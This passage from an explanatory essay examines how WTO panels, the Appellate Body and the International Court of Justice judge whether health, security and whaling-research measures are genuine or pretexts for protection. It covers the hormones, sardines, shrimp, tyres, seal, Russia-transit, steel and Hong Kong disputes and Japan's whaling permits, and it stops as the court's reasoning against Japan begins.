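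The EU won on the charge of disguised restriction. The panel had compared the hormones with carbadox, an antimicrobial drug that European farmers could feed to piglets. Carbadox was a known carcinogen, but the EU set no limit for its residues in pork and allowed no residues of the growth hormones in beef. The panel thought the EU treated them differently because it had too much beef and wanted to limit supply, whereas it had no surplus of pork and wanted its pig farmers to stay competitive. Official documents also mentioned reducing the beef surplus and helping domestic producers, and before the ban European farmers had used hormones on fewer animals than North American farmers.

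The Appellate Body agreed that the difference in treatment between the two kinds of drug was unjustifiable. But Article 5.5 also requires proof that such a difference results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade, and the judges called the inconsistency only a "warning" signal. They then looked at how the ban worked and how it had come about. The ban also applied to European farmers, and four or five EU member states had previously allowed some of the hormones. The legislative record showed deep public anxiety about cancer and illegal drugs, and a need to replace conflicting national rules. Nobody had suggested that European beef producers had lobbied for the import ban. The judges concluded that the evidence did not support the panel's suspicion.

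### The sardines case

The EU lost its next major dispute over a Codex standard without any inquiry into its motives. A 1989 regulation allowed only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in the eastern North Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea, to be sold in the EU as preserved sardines. Peru exported a related Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*. The Codex standard also reserved the plain name "sardines" for the European species, but it let sellers of 20 other species use the word with a qualifier, as in "Peruvian sardines". The EU regulation prohibited these qualified names as well.

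In the WTO Appellate Body's *European Communities* (2002), the EU argued that an international standard should count only if the body that issued it had adopted it by consensus. The judges disagreed, because the drafters of the TBT Agreement had started from an existing definition of a standard that required consensus and had left that requirement out. Nobody had shown that the sardine standard in dispute lacked consensus, but the ruling means that a standard adopted by a narrow majority can be used against governments that opposed it.

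The EU also claimed that it had used the standard as a basis for its rule, since both reserved the plain name for the same fish. But its rule followed only the part of the standard that suited the EU and contradicted the rest. The EU argued that its regulation did not concern other species, which the judges compared to saying that a minimum driving age of 16 does not concern anyone under 16.

The remaining question was whether the Codex standard would fail to achieve the EU's aims of protecting consumers, keeping the market transparent and ensuring fair competition, which Peru accepted as legitimate. The answer depended on whether Europeans thought "sardines" meant only *Sardina pilchardus*, in which case a tin of "Peruvian sardines" might mislead them. The evidence suggested that they did not think this. A dictionary of aquatic animals published with the European Commission's help listed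 "sardine" as a common name for the Peruvian fish, and Canadian exporters had sold herring as sardines in Britain and the Netherlands.

The EU admitted that in some member states the regulation itself had created the consumer expectations the EU was now citing. The panel warned that accepting this argument would allow "self-justifying" trade barriers, because a government could teach its consumers to expect the home product and then restrict imports to protect that expectation. The Appellate Body held that Peru had to prove the Codex standard was good enough, and that Peru had done so. The panel did not need to decide whether the regulation discriminated against Peru or restricted trade more than necessary.

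### The two steps of Article XX

Many disputes over health or the environment do not depend on an international standard. GATT generally forbids import bans and worse treatment for foreign goods, but Article XX excuses a measure that passes a two-step test. First, the measure must fall under one of the listed grounds. These cover, among others, measures "necessary" to protect public morals or human, animal or plant life or health. They also cover measures relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, but only if the government also restricts production or consumption at home.

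The government must then satisfy the article's opening paragraph, which lawyers call the chapeau. It forbids a government to use a measure as a hidden trade barrier, or to apply it so that it discriminates, arbitrarily or without good reason, between countries whose conditions are the same (NUS Centre for International Law, *WTO Unit 8 General Exceptions*, 2017). Article XXI, the security exception, has no such paragraph. In each of the four disputes below, the measure passed the first step but failed the second, at least initially.

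US-Gasoline, decided in 1996, concerned American rules for cleaner petrol. Domestic refiners had to match the quality of their own 1990 petrol, while importers had to meet an average unrelated to what they had sold before. A domestic refiner whose petrol had been worse than average could therefore keep selling petrol that an importer could not. The WTO Appellate Body accepted that the rules served to conserve clean air. The United States said it could not easily verify foreign refiners' data, but it had not seriously tried to work with their governments to do so. It had also considered what the common average would cost domestic refiners, but not what it would cost foreign ones.

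US-Shrimp (1998) concerned a complaint by India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand about a United States ban on shrimp from countries that did not require trawlers to use devices that let sea turtles escape from the nets. The Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles was a valid aim but ruled against how the United States applied the ban. It insisted on essentially its own programme whatever the conditions elsewhere, and turned away shrimp caught with the right device if they came from an uncertified country. It had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but not with the complainants, who also got much less time to adapt. The United States then began accepting comparably effective programmes and offered negotiations, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the ban as newly applied.

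Brazil-Retreaded Tyres (2007) shows how the necessity test works. Retreaded tyres are worn tyres with a new tread, and they wear out sooner than new ones. Brazil banned imports of them because piles of waste tyres catch fire and breed mosquitoes that spread dengue. To decide whether the ban was necessary, the tribunals weighed its contribution to health against the damage to trade, taking into account how important the aim was. They then examined the alternatives the EU had suggested, such as better disposal of old tyres. An alternative counts only if the government can reasonably use it and it gives the same protection. None qualified, because Brazil was already using some of them and others were expensive or carried health risks of their own.

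But after a Mercosur tribunal ruled against the ban, Brazil exempted retreaded tyres imported from other members of Mercosur, a South American trade bloc. Brazilian courts also let domestic retreaders import used tyres as raw material. USTR's *Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres* recounts that the panel accepted the exemption as long as imports were too few to undermine the ban, but the Appellate Body reversed this. The Appellate Body asked whether the reason for the discrimination was related to the aim of the measure, a test that InforMEA, a UN-backed portal on environmental treaties, also highlights. A tyre from Uruguay creates as much waste as one from Europe. Brazil could have raised a health defence before the Mercosur tribunal but did not.

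The EU banned most seal products because the public objected to the cruelty of commercial hunts, and in EC-Seal Products (2014) the Appellate Body accepted the ban as necessary to protect public morals. But it objected to how the EU had designed and applied an exception for traditional hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. Seals can suffer in those hunts too, and the criteria were loose enough that products of hunts that were really commercial might qualify. In practice the exception benefited Greenland, an autonomous part of the Kingdom of Denmark, far more than Canada's Inuit, and the EU had done too little to help Canadian Inuit use it. The EU tightened the exception in 2015 and kept the ban.

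### Signs of a pretext

Five signs recur in these disputes. Each can point to hidden protection of home producers, but each can also appear in an honest rule.

| Sign | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment of like cases | Strict on hormones in beef, lenient on carbadox in pork | Governments regulate risks one at a time, as they come to notice |
| Poor fit between measure and aim | Tyres from Mercosur escape a ban meant to reduce waste | A court ruling or a political compromise forced the gap |
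| A less restrictive alternative | A label reading "Peruvian sardines" | The alternative costs more or is harder to enforce |
| Missing evidence | No study of misuse of hormones on farms | The danger is new, and research takes time |
| Exemptions for home producers | American refiners keep their own baselines | Regulators have better data on domestic firms |

Exemptions for domestic producers are usually the strongest evidence of protectionism, because the government has declared a product harmful and then spared its own industry. A lack of scientific evidence is a weaker sign of motive, since a government may sincerely fear something it has not studied, and a protectionist government may have excellent studies. Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement partly accommodates sincere fear. It permits provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient, provided the government bases them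 on what is known, seeks more information and reviews them within a reasonable time. The EU did not rely on this provision in the original hormones case.

### When a health rule also helps home industry

Disputed measures usually mix health protection with protectionism. The hormone ban responded to a real fear of cancer, but it also suited an oversupplied beef market. The panel treated the economic benefit as evidence of the ban's purpose. The Appellate Body thought that laws normally have several purposes, and it looked for something in the ban's design that health could not explain.

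Almost any strict product rule helps some domestic firm, so a tribunal that condemned every such benefit would leave few health rules in place. Identifying the main motive of a legislature with hundreds of members would be largely guesswork. Judges can more easily ask which parts of a rule its stated aim fails to explain, and rule against those parts. This approach let the United States keep its turtle protection rules and the EU keep its ban on seal products. Brazil could ban imported retreaded tyres even though the ban helped its own retreaders, but it could not justify letting those retreaders import used tyres that created the same waste.

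A careful government can still exploit the approach. If its own producers have already stopped using a substance, a ban that applies equally to everyone costs them little and their foreign competitors a lot. The panel noticed this in the hormones case. The EU replied that North American farmers used more hormones only because their governments had long allowed it. That is true, but those farmers still bore most of the cost. Such a ban has no exemption that could reveal protectionism, so tribunals have to rely on the evidence for the risk and on whether a milder measure would work. The EU lost the case because it had not assessed the risk properly, although the judges did not believe that it had acted in bad faith.

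### Are the judges overruling voters?

Critics object most strongly to rulings like this one. Elected ministers had banned hormones that their voters feared and had held their own farmers to the same ban. A few trade lawyers in Geneva then told them that their studies were inadequate, partly because Codex had approved the hormones by a margin of four votes. How much risk a society should accept is a question of values, and requiring risk assessments can make it look purely technical. The requirement also favours governments that can afford the research.

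Defenders reply that tribunals leave the level of protection to governments. Marceau and Trachtman, in *A Map of the World Trade Organization Law of Domestic Regulation*, write that GATT and the SPS and TBT agreements together define how much freedom to regulate members retain. The seals ruling suggests that this can include freedom to act on moral grounds. Marceau (2014), in *A Comment on the Appellate Body Report in EC-Seal Products*, writes that the ruling refined the balance between market access and members' right to put other concerns first. When the hormones dispute returned in 2008, the Appellate Body also clarified how far panels may question a government's science. According to the EU's account in WTO (2008), panels should only check that a government's risk assessment has coherent reasoning and respectable evidence behind it, and should not redo the assessment or pick the best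 science.

Foreign producers also cannot vote in the country whose rules shut them out, so its legislature has little reason to consider them. International review gives their governments a hearing. This argument strongly supports rulings against discrimination, as in the petrol case. It is weaker when a country has imposed the same costs on its own producers, because they can vote and could have resisted the rule.

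A ruling cannot repeal a law, either. The EU kept its hormone ban despite retaliatory duties. antidumping.vn's *WTO Appeals body rejects claim that EU hormones ban breaks WTO rules* reports that in 1999 the United States was authorised to impose duties of 100 per cent on EU exports worth 116.8 million US dollars a year, and Canada on exports worth 11.3 million Canadian dollars. Part of the cost fell on European exporters of unrelated goods. In 2003 the EU adopted a new version of the ban, citing substantial evidence that one of the hormones, oestradiol, could cause cancer. The Appellate Body did not settle whether the new version was lawful. In 2009 the EU and the United States struck a deal under which the EU kept the ban, which its voters wanted, and opened a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle.

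### Appeals "into the void"

The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks all appointments, and every seat is now empty. Do Hyun-jung (2026) reports in the South Korean newspaper *Herald Business* that Washington accuses the tribunal of creating obligations that governments never agreed to, treating its past rulings as binding precedent and missing its 90-day deadline. Do adds that many observers also attribute the blocking to the tribunal's frequent rulings against American measures to protect domestic industry. On 25 September 2026, the United States blocked the start of the selection process for the hundredth time (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

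World Trade Organization panels still hear complaints, but a government that loses can keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to a tribunal that no longer functions. In 2020 a panel ruled against American tariffs on Chinese goods, which the United States had defended under Article XX as necessary to protect public morals from unfair Chinese trade practices. The panel found that the United States had not explained how the tariffs served that aim. The United States appealed, which left the case unresolved, and the tariffs stayed in place.

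Most losing governments do not appeal into the void. A director at the WTO counted 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year, in Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Members had filed 55 new cases between the start of the paralysis and October 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), which also quotes the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calling it a myth that the system does not function. These figures suggest that many governments still value a ruling, but a government using health as a pretext is among the most likely to appeal into the void.

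The paralysis of the WTO's Appellate Body can also hurt governments that regulate in good faith. The Appellate Body overturned one panel's finding that the EU had used its hormone ban as a disguised restriction on trade, and another's ruling that the EU, rather than Peru, had the burden of proof in the sardines dispute. Today a panel's mistake on such a point would stand unless the losing side blocked the whole ruling by appealing.

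Some members have built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), whose parties promise to take appeals against one another to arbitrators and accept the result. In March 2026 it had 61 of the WTO's 166 members, including the EU, China and Brazil, and had resolved two appeals (WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*). Okonjo-Iweala argued that its success lay less in the number of appeals than in its parties' promise not to block rulings. The United States has not joined, so a panel ruling on whether an American health measure is genuine becomes binding only if the losing side does not appeal.

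## The national security exception in trade law

A government that restricts imports on health grounds may have to defend the restriction before a WTO panel. The United States argues that a government citing national security does not, because GATT's security exception leaves the judgment entirely to the state that uses it. If that is right, any member can escape almost any commitment in the agreement by citing national security.

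### Who decides what is necessary

Article XXI of GATT has three paragraphs. The first lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, and the third lets it carry out its duties under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace. Nearly all the argument is about paragraph (b), which permits "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations:

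- The action relates to fissionable materials, such as enriched uranium, or to the materials they come from.
- The action relates to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment.
- The government takes the action "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Under the health exception in Article XX, a tribunal decides whether a measure is necessary. The words "which it considers" in the security exception give at least part of that decision to the government, but the wording does not make clear how much. Suppose a country limits imports of boots and cites an emergency abroad. On the narrowest reading, the country decides only whether it needs the limit. On a wider reading, it also decides whether its supply of boots is an essential security interest. On the widest, it also decides whether there is an emergency,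 which would make the clause wholly self-judging, and no panel could find against a state that invoked it.

### The case for leaving it to the state

The United States reads the exception most broadly. USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2022), a summary of its arguments in a dispute with Hong Kong, describes protecting essential security as a sovereign right that WTO members never agreed to submit to legal review. In the same dispute, USTR's *U.S. Oral Opening Statement* (2021) called the judgment of what essential security requires "inherently political and subjective".

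When Ukraine brought a case against Russia, the United States supported Russia's reading of Article XXI. The United States accepted that the panel could hear the case but argued that it could make no findings, since no legal criteria exist for judging what a state considers essential to its security. Russia asked the panel only to note that Russia had invoked the article, and added that trade judges are in no position to determine whether sovereign states are at war. Such claims are also hard to review in practice because a government may be unable to prove a threat without revealing what its intelligence services know.

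### The case for partial review

*Russia* (2019), a WTO panel report in a case brought by Ukraine, was the first to interpret Article XXI. The panel conceded that the grammar could support the widest reading, under which a government decides for itself whether one of the article's three situations exists. It rejected that reading because the situations are there to limit a government's discretion and would then limit nothing. Whether a war is under way is a question of fact. The panel also thought that members could not rely on one another's commitments if each could cancel its own simply by choosing to.

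The drafting history supports the same conclusion. In July 1947 the American delegation debated whether to let a state judge for itself both that its action was necessary and that it related to the listed topics. One delegate said it would be better to abandon the negotiations than to let governments escape their obligations on the pretext of security. The delegation voted in favor of his position.

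Later that month the Dutch delegate asked what counted as an emergency. He wanted to know whether his country could claim one because several peace treaties were still unsigned, and so protect its farmers to have as much food as possible. The American delegate replied that the drafters had tried to avoid an exception that would permit "anything under the sun". They had been thinking mainly of the period before the United States entered the Second World War, when it already had to control its trade tightly. But he also said that nobody could deny a state the right to determine its own security interests in wartime.

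Pinchis-Paulsen's *Trade Multilateralism and U.S. National Security* uses archives to reconstruct how the exception came about, and links the renewed debate over its meaning to an unprecedented number of security disputes at the WTO. This history is awkward for the United States, whose delegation chose the narrower wording, but it does not support full review either.

Several governments that joined Ukraine's case as third parties took intermediate positions on how far a panel could review a security measure. Australia and Brazil wanted the state to largely decide whether a measure was necessary, while a panel could check other conditions. Singapore considered even the existence of an emergency inherently subjective and wanted panels to examine, at most, whether a government had acted capriciously.

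### Swedish shoes and forty years of restraint

In 1975 Sweden announced import quotas on leather shoes, plastic shoes and rubber boots. According to the history of the clause appended to the WTO report, Sweden said the decline of its shoe industry had become a critical threat to its economic defence. It said it needed enough factories to supply essential goods if war or another emergency cut off imports.

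Sweden's argument had some merit for a neutral country, since a government cannot wait for a war to begin before it builds a shoe industry. But Sweden had also told its trading partners that the quotas would give the industry time to overcome difficulties that it blamed on high production costs and a liberal trade policy, which are the usual grounds for temporary import relief under Article XIX. Other governments, which had unemployment of their own, doubted that GATT allowed the quotas. Sweden claimed only to be acting in "the spirit of Article XXI" and offered to consult anyone affected. It ended the quotas on leather and plastic shoes in July 1977.

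Austria kept its restrictions for longer. In 1970 it defended limits on imports of penicillin and related medicines as a way to keep a local source of supply for an emergency. A group of senior GATT officials observed that other countries managed without such limits, so Austria should be able to too. This argument was an informal version of the necessity test, and Austria ignored it until 1990, when it abolished the restrictions in a wider trade negotiation.

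Most uses of GATT's security exception had little to do with protecting industry. In 1982, during the Falklands conflict, the European Communities, Canada and Australia stopped imports from Argentina and claimed they needed no one's approval. Argentina asked for an official interpretation of the exception. Members instead agreed that governments using it should inform the others as fully as possible, and that those affected kept their full rights under GATT.

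The United States imposed a total trade embargo on Nicaragua in 1985, calling Nicaragua's policies a threat to its national security. Nicaragua thought it absurd that it could threaten a country as large as the United States. The United States accepted a GATT panel only on condition that it did not examine whether the use of Article XXI was valid, and the panel concluded that it could find the United States neither in breach of its obligations nor in compliance with them. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, applying a bilateral treaty, held that the embargo was not necessary for American security. But the court pointed out that the treaty said only "necessary" and that GATT was worded differently.

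The 2019 panel's survey found that governments had mostly used the emergency provision during armed conflicts and acute crises. They apparently understood that making a weak claim would encourage others to make weak claims against them. This restraint lasted as long as the largest trading powers all expected to lose more from others copying them than they would gain from using the clause.

### Russia's transit bans and the four-part test

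Relations between Russia and Ukraine collapsed in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. From January 2016, Russia stopped Ukrainian lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan, and later Kyrgyzstan, from entering directly from Ukraine. They had to enter from Belarus, under seal, and Russia barred some goods altogether. Ukraine complained to the WTO that year.

The panel first asked whether there was an emergency in international relations. It defined this as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic disputes do not qualify unless they affect defence, military interests or public order. The panel found that an emergency existed and that Russia had acted during it, based on United Nations resolutions, one of which recognised an armed conflict, and on other countries' sanctions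 against Russia.

The panel next considered whether Russia had identified an essential security interest. These interests concern a state's basic functions, such as protecting its territory and population from external threats and keeping order at home. Each state generally defines them for itself, but must do so in good faith and cannot relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security one. It must also explain the interest, and the further the situation is from armed conflict, the more detail it must give. Russia had said little beyond describing its circumstances as a "hypothetical question" and pointing to a passage in one of Ukraine's own reports to the WTO. Because there was a war on Russia's border, the panel accepted this as "minimally satisfactory".

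The panel then applied a test of minimum plausibility, asking whether the bans were so remote from the emergency that Russia could not plausibly have adopted them to protect its security. Ukraine said that Russia was retaliating for Ukraine's trade agreement with the EU. The panel agreed that the 2016 measures were an immediate response to that agreement, but found that it only partly explained them, because Ukraine's turn towards the EU was closely connected to the wider conflict. The panel concluded that the bans met the test and left it entirely to Russia to decide whether they were necessary.

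| Question | The American reading | The 2019 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a war or emergency? | The state decides | The panel decides |
| Did the state act during it? | The state decides | The panel decides |
| Which security interests are essential? | The state decides | The state decides, but must explain them in good faith |
| Could the measure plausibly protect them? | The state decides | The panel decides, and asks for little |
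| Is the measure necessary? | The state decides | The state decides |

Russia therefore won the case, although the panel rejected its argument that it alone could decide whether the security exception applied. A case note, *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, calls it unusual for a WTO panel to find no breach. Members adopted the panel's report on 26 April 2019.

The test can reliably expose a false emergency, but it is poor at detecting commercial motives during a real one. The panel also considered responsibility for the emergency irrelevant, so a state can invoke the exception in a crisis it caused.

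The plausibility requirement does have some force. Saudi Arabia cut off relations with Qatar in 2017, and Qatar later complained that Saudi authorities were failing to act against beoutQ, a pirate broadcaster using the signal of a Qatari sports channel. In 2020 a panel applied the same test to an identical clause in the WTO agreement on intellectual property. It accepted that Saudi Arabia could keep the Qatari company from hiring Saudi lawyers, as part of ending all contact. But it saw no connection between security and the refusal to prosecute the pirates, who were also harming rights holders from other countries.

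### Steel, aluminium and Hong Kong labels

In March 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which allows the president to restrict imports that threaten national security. The official reasoning, which resembled Sweden's, was that cheap imports were closing mills the country might need in a crisis. The defence secretary, James Mattis, wrote at the time that the armed forces needed only about 3 per cent of American steel and aluminium production, and he worried about the effect on allies.

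China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye brought separate WTO complaints against the US tariffs. The United States argued that the emergency was a worldwide excess of steelmaking capacity. It also made a grammatical argument in USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary*, that the phrase about war or emergency describes when a state acts and does not restrict the interests it may protect. In December 2022 the panels ruled against the United States in all four cases. They held that an emergency must be comparable to war in its gravity for international relations, and that excess capacity did not meet this standard. Third World Network reports that the panels recommended bringing the tariffs into line with GATT.

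The Hong Kong dispute concerned origin labels on goods. After China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, the United States ended much of its separate treatment of the territory. The case note *United States–Origin Marking Requirement* describes a rule, announced that August, that required goods made in Hong Kong to be marked "China" instead of "Hong Kong". Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, complained that no other member's goods had to carry another member's name.

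The WTO's *United States* (2022), the panel report on the Hong Kong labels, confirmed that a panel may review whether an emergency exists. The panel accepted that the United States and other members were deeply concerned about human rights in Hong Kong. But it found that the situation lacked the "requisite gravity" (quoted in the South China Morning Post), because an emergency had to be a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations. In both the steel and Hong Kong disputes, the panels found no emergency, so they never had to decide whether the US government had acted in good faith.

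The United States kept requiring Hong Kong goods to be labelled as made in China. Semafor's *WTO rules US can't say Hong Kong products are made in China* quotes a spokesperson for the US Trade Representative as saying the United States would "not cede our judgment or decision-making over essential security matters to the WTO". In January 2023 the United States appealed all five reports to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the appeals. USTR's *Origin Marking Requirement* lists the Hong Kong case as pending.

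The American objection has some merit. A country can become dependent on a hostile supplier over years without a near-breakdown in international relations, and by the time one occurs it may be too late to rebuild an industry. The panels' reading leaves governments little room to prepare before then unless the goods supply the military. However, steel tariffs that also applied to close allies were a poor remedy for dependence on an adversary.

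### Security as an ordinary reason for tariffs

The United States used its security law much more widely in 2025. In March it ended some countries' exemptions from the steel and aluminium tariffs and raised the aluminium rate from 10 to 25 per cent, the same as for steel. In June it doubled both rates for nearly every country. It also imposed tariffs on cars in April, copper products in August, and timber, upholstered furniture and kitchen cabinets in October. The products added in October are no more closely connected to defence than the shoes Sweden once restricted on security grounds.

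In April 2025, the US president declared the country's trade deficits a national emergency and imposed tariffs on most of the world under an emergency powers law. The Supreme Court held in February 2026 that this law does not authorise tariffs. The ruling left the Section 232 tariffs in place and concerned only American law, but it shows that a domestic court can sometimes restrain a government that refuses international review.

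Governments have also tightened controls on exports. The United States has restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China since October 2022, and China complained to the WTO that December. In April 2025 China, also citing national security, began to require licences for exports of several rare earth metals and the magnets made from them. These controls may be lawful even without an emergency, because governments can invoke the provision for goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. Chips and magnets are used in both weapons and consumer products.

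The scope of that provision is disputed even for much simpler goods. The WTO report describes a long argument over Brazil's import licences for nitrocellulose, an ingredient in explosives. The EU objected that industrial nitrocellulose is used in printing ink and nail varnish, and Brazil answered that the substance is risky whatever its use.

Even when the danger is real, a government can undermine its security case for restricting a sale by allowing the sale in return for money. In December 2025 the American president agreed to let Nvidia sell a powerful AI chip to approved customers in China if the government received 25 per cent of the proceeds, although the payment does not make the chips any less useful to a foreign army. A 25 per cent security tariff on certain advanced chips followed in January 2026.

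James Bacchus, a former member of the Appellate Body, warned in an essay for the Cato Institute that if security measures become normal, "the exceptions will become the rules". Such measures came much closer to being normal in 2025.

### Paying instead of proving

Because the United States will not accept review of its security claims, some trade specialists have proposed to stop testing whether such claims are genuine. A government could invoke security but would have to compensate the members whose trade it harmed. Simon Lester and Huan Zhu set out such a scheme in 2019, modelled on import relief under Article XIX. The government would offer lower tariffs on other goods, and if that was not enough, its trading partners could raise tariffs on its exports to a similar value.

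During the drafting of GATT in 1947, Australia asked whether security measures would be open to dispute settlement. The American delegate said that other members could not call a proper use of the security exception a violation, but that a member harmed by it should still be able to "seek redress of some kind". GATT's procedure for this is the non-violation complaint, in which a government claims that a lawful measure has deprived it of benefits it could reasonably expect.

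Nicaragua tried that procedure against the embargo. The United States agreed that Article XXI did not rule out such a complaint, but denied that the panel should presume any loss of benefits. The panel declined to rule on the point because it saw no practical use in a ruling. The United States would not have had to lift the embargo, and Nicaragua had no trade left with which to retaliate. Nicaragua then asked that other countries be allowed to give its exports better terms, which would have shifted the burden of compensation to governments that had not imposed the embargo.

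Some governments have tried to retaliate against the American steel tariffs on their own authority, treating them as import relief in disguise, which would entitle those governments to rebalance trade. India notified the WTO of such a plan in May 2025, and the United States replied that its tariffs were security measures and gave India no such right. A panel had ruled in 2023 that China broke the rules by retaliating on this ground. As matters stand, a state that labels protection as security avoids the rebalancing it would face if it openly called the measure import relief.

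Compensation would remove that advantage. If American furniture tariffs cost another member 1 billion dollars a year in exports, that member could impose duties that cost American exporters about as much. Those exporters would have a reason to lobby against the tariffs. No panel would have to examine secret intelligence or accuse a government of lying. The scheme should work best against measures like Sweden's quotas, which the government valued largely because they moved sales to domestic firms.

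It would do much less against a government that is willing to lose trade to coerce another country, as the United States was with Nicaragua. A large economy can afford to pay, while a small one may be unable to pay or to retaliate effectively. Money is also an odd remedy for a measure like the Hong Kong label, which had a political purpose and a commercial cost that is hard to calculate. The members would still need an arbitrator to set the amount, and they could not create the new right without American consent.

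The scheme also requires compensation whether the security claim is genuine or false. A country that stopped buying from a neighbour that had invaded it would owe the invader compensation. Drafters could avoid this by waiving payment during a war or comparable emergency, but then someone other than the state invoking the exception would have to decide whether the emergency was real.

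## Objections and research permits in the whaling convention

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, signed in Washington in 1946, gives governments two ways to avoid a common rule while remaining members. A government can object to a new rule within a time limit, without citing an emergency or any other reason, or it can issue its own permits to kill whales for scientific research. Norway still hunts under an objection. Japan first objected and then turned to research permits. The International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's main research programme in 2014.

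### How the Commission changes its rules

The convention sets catch limits in an annex called the Schedule, not in its main text. The Schedule also covers protected species, seasons and closed waters. The International Whaling Commission, in which each member government has one vote, can amend the Schedule with three quarters of the votes cast. Amendments must be based on scientific findings and consider the interests of whalers and of people who buy whale products.

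Under the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), an amendment takes effect 90 days after the Commission notifies the members, unless one of them objects before then. An objection postpones the amendment for everyone by another 90 days, during which other members can also object. If one objects near the end of this second period, the rest get 30 days to respond. The amendment then binds every member except those that objected, which can stay exempt for as long as they like.

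The extra time to object protects whaling nations from one another. When one fleet is exempt from a catch limit, its competitors lose whales to it, so their governments get a chance to opt out as well. The withdrawal clause works similarly. A government can leave on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January, and any other member can leave on the same date by giving notice within a month of hearing about it. These provisions are fair to competitors, but they make it easier for a single objection or departure to undo a rule.

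Australia, which later sued Japan over whaling, used the objection procedure early on. A circular to members, *Amendments To The Schedule To The Above-Mentioned Convention*, records that an Australian objection delayed a rule on sperm whales until February 1952, while the other amendments took effect in November 1951.

### Three responses to the moratorium

In 1982 the Commission voted to set all catch limits for commercial whaling at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season at sea and the 1986 coastal season. The vote was 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, and two more votes against would have defeated the proposal. The Commission promised to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 and consider setting other limits. The moratorium is still in force.

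Norway objected to the moratorium in time and has never withdrawn its objection. It paused commercial whaling after the 1987 season but resumed in 1993. It sets its own quota for minke whales, a small species that numbers more than 100,000 in the north-east Atlantic. The other members can criticise the hunt but cannot call it a breach of the moratorium.

Japan also objected in time but withdrew its objection in 1986. It had a large fishing fleet in American waters, and an American law required the US government to cut the fishing rights of any country whose whaling undermined the Commission. Australia later told the International Court of Justice that Japan withdrew under pressure, particularly the prospect of American trade sanctions. The convention has no penalty for objecting, so the threatened penalties came entirely from another member's domestic law.

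Iceland's parliament decided by a single vote not to object to the moratorium, which left the country bound by it. Iceland left the Commission in 1992 and later asked to return with a reservation to the moratorium. The Commission refused to accept the reservation in 2001, then readmitted Iceland in October 2002 by 19 votes to 18. More than a dozen governments objected to the reservation. Iceland had promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, and resumed it in October of that year.

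The critics had a good reason to object. The deadline forces a government to decide soon after a vote whether to accept the new rule. It means little if a member that missed it can leave the convention and rejoin with a reservation that excludes the rule. But the Commission had to choose between accepting a member with a reservation and having a whaling nation outside the convention.

### Permits to kill whales for research

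Article VIII of the convention lets any member authorise its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government decides how many, and the rest of the convention does not apply to whales killed under a valid permit. A 1937 whaling agreement already provided for such permits, long before the moratorium. The Commission's Scientific Committee comments on proposed permits but cannot block them. The convention also requires governments to process the whales as far as practicable, so the meat can be sold.

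Japan began JARPA, a research programme in the Antarctic, in the first season after the moratorium became binding on it. Japan said the moratorium had been justified by a lack of the data on whale stocks needed to manage commercial whaling properly, so it was best to start collecting them quickly. Australia called the programme a disguise, citing a Japanese official who had said in 1983 that the government wanted "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Japan replied that Australia had taken such statements out of context.

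The table shows the three Antarctic programmes. Japan also killed whales for research in the North Pacific, but the court case did not cover that whaling.

| Programme | Seasons | Whales to be killed each year | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JARPA | 1987–88 to 2004–05 | 300 minke at first, later 400, plus or minus 10 per cent | More than 6,700 minke |
| JARPA II | 2005–06 to 2013–14 | 850 minke, plus or minus 10 per cent; 50 fin and 50 humpback after a two-year trial | About 3,600 minke, 18 fin and no humpback, in the evidence before the court |
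| NEWREP-A | 2015–16 to 2018–19 | 333 minke | 333 minke each season |

### The test the court applied

Australia took Japan to court over JARPA II in May 2010. It could do so because both countries had already accepted the court's jurisdiction, Japan as recently as 2007.

The central question was who decides whether a hunt is for science. Japan wanted the judges to intervene only if its decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings it accepted a stricter test, under which the decision had to be objectively reasonable and supported by coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence. This is close to the standard the WTO's Appellate Body set for risk assessments in 2008, when the hormones dispute came before it again.

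In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice held that a state has discretion to refuse a permit or attach conditions to it, but that the purpose of the killing "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". The court asked whether Japan's programme involved scientific research and, if so, whether its design and operation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. The court did not ask whether the aims were important or whether Japan had chosen the best way to pursue them.

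Like the WTO's Appellate Body in the hormones case, the court did not try to identify a main motive. An official's wish to continue whaling would not disqualify a programme, but the research aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed. Japan could sell the meat to pay for research, but it could not raise more money by killing more whales than the research reasonably required.

### The facts that counted against Japan

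The court accepted that JARPA II could broadly be called scientific research, and that scientists cannot examine a whale's stomach contents or internal organs without killing it. It ruled against Japan because Japan could not explain the scale of the killing.

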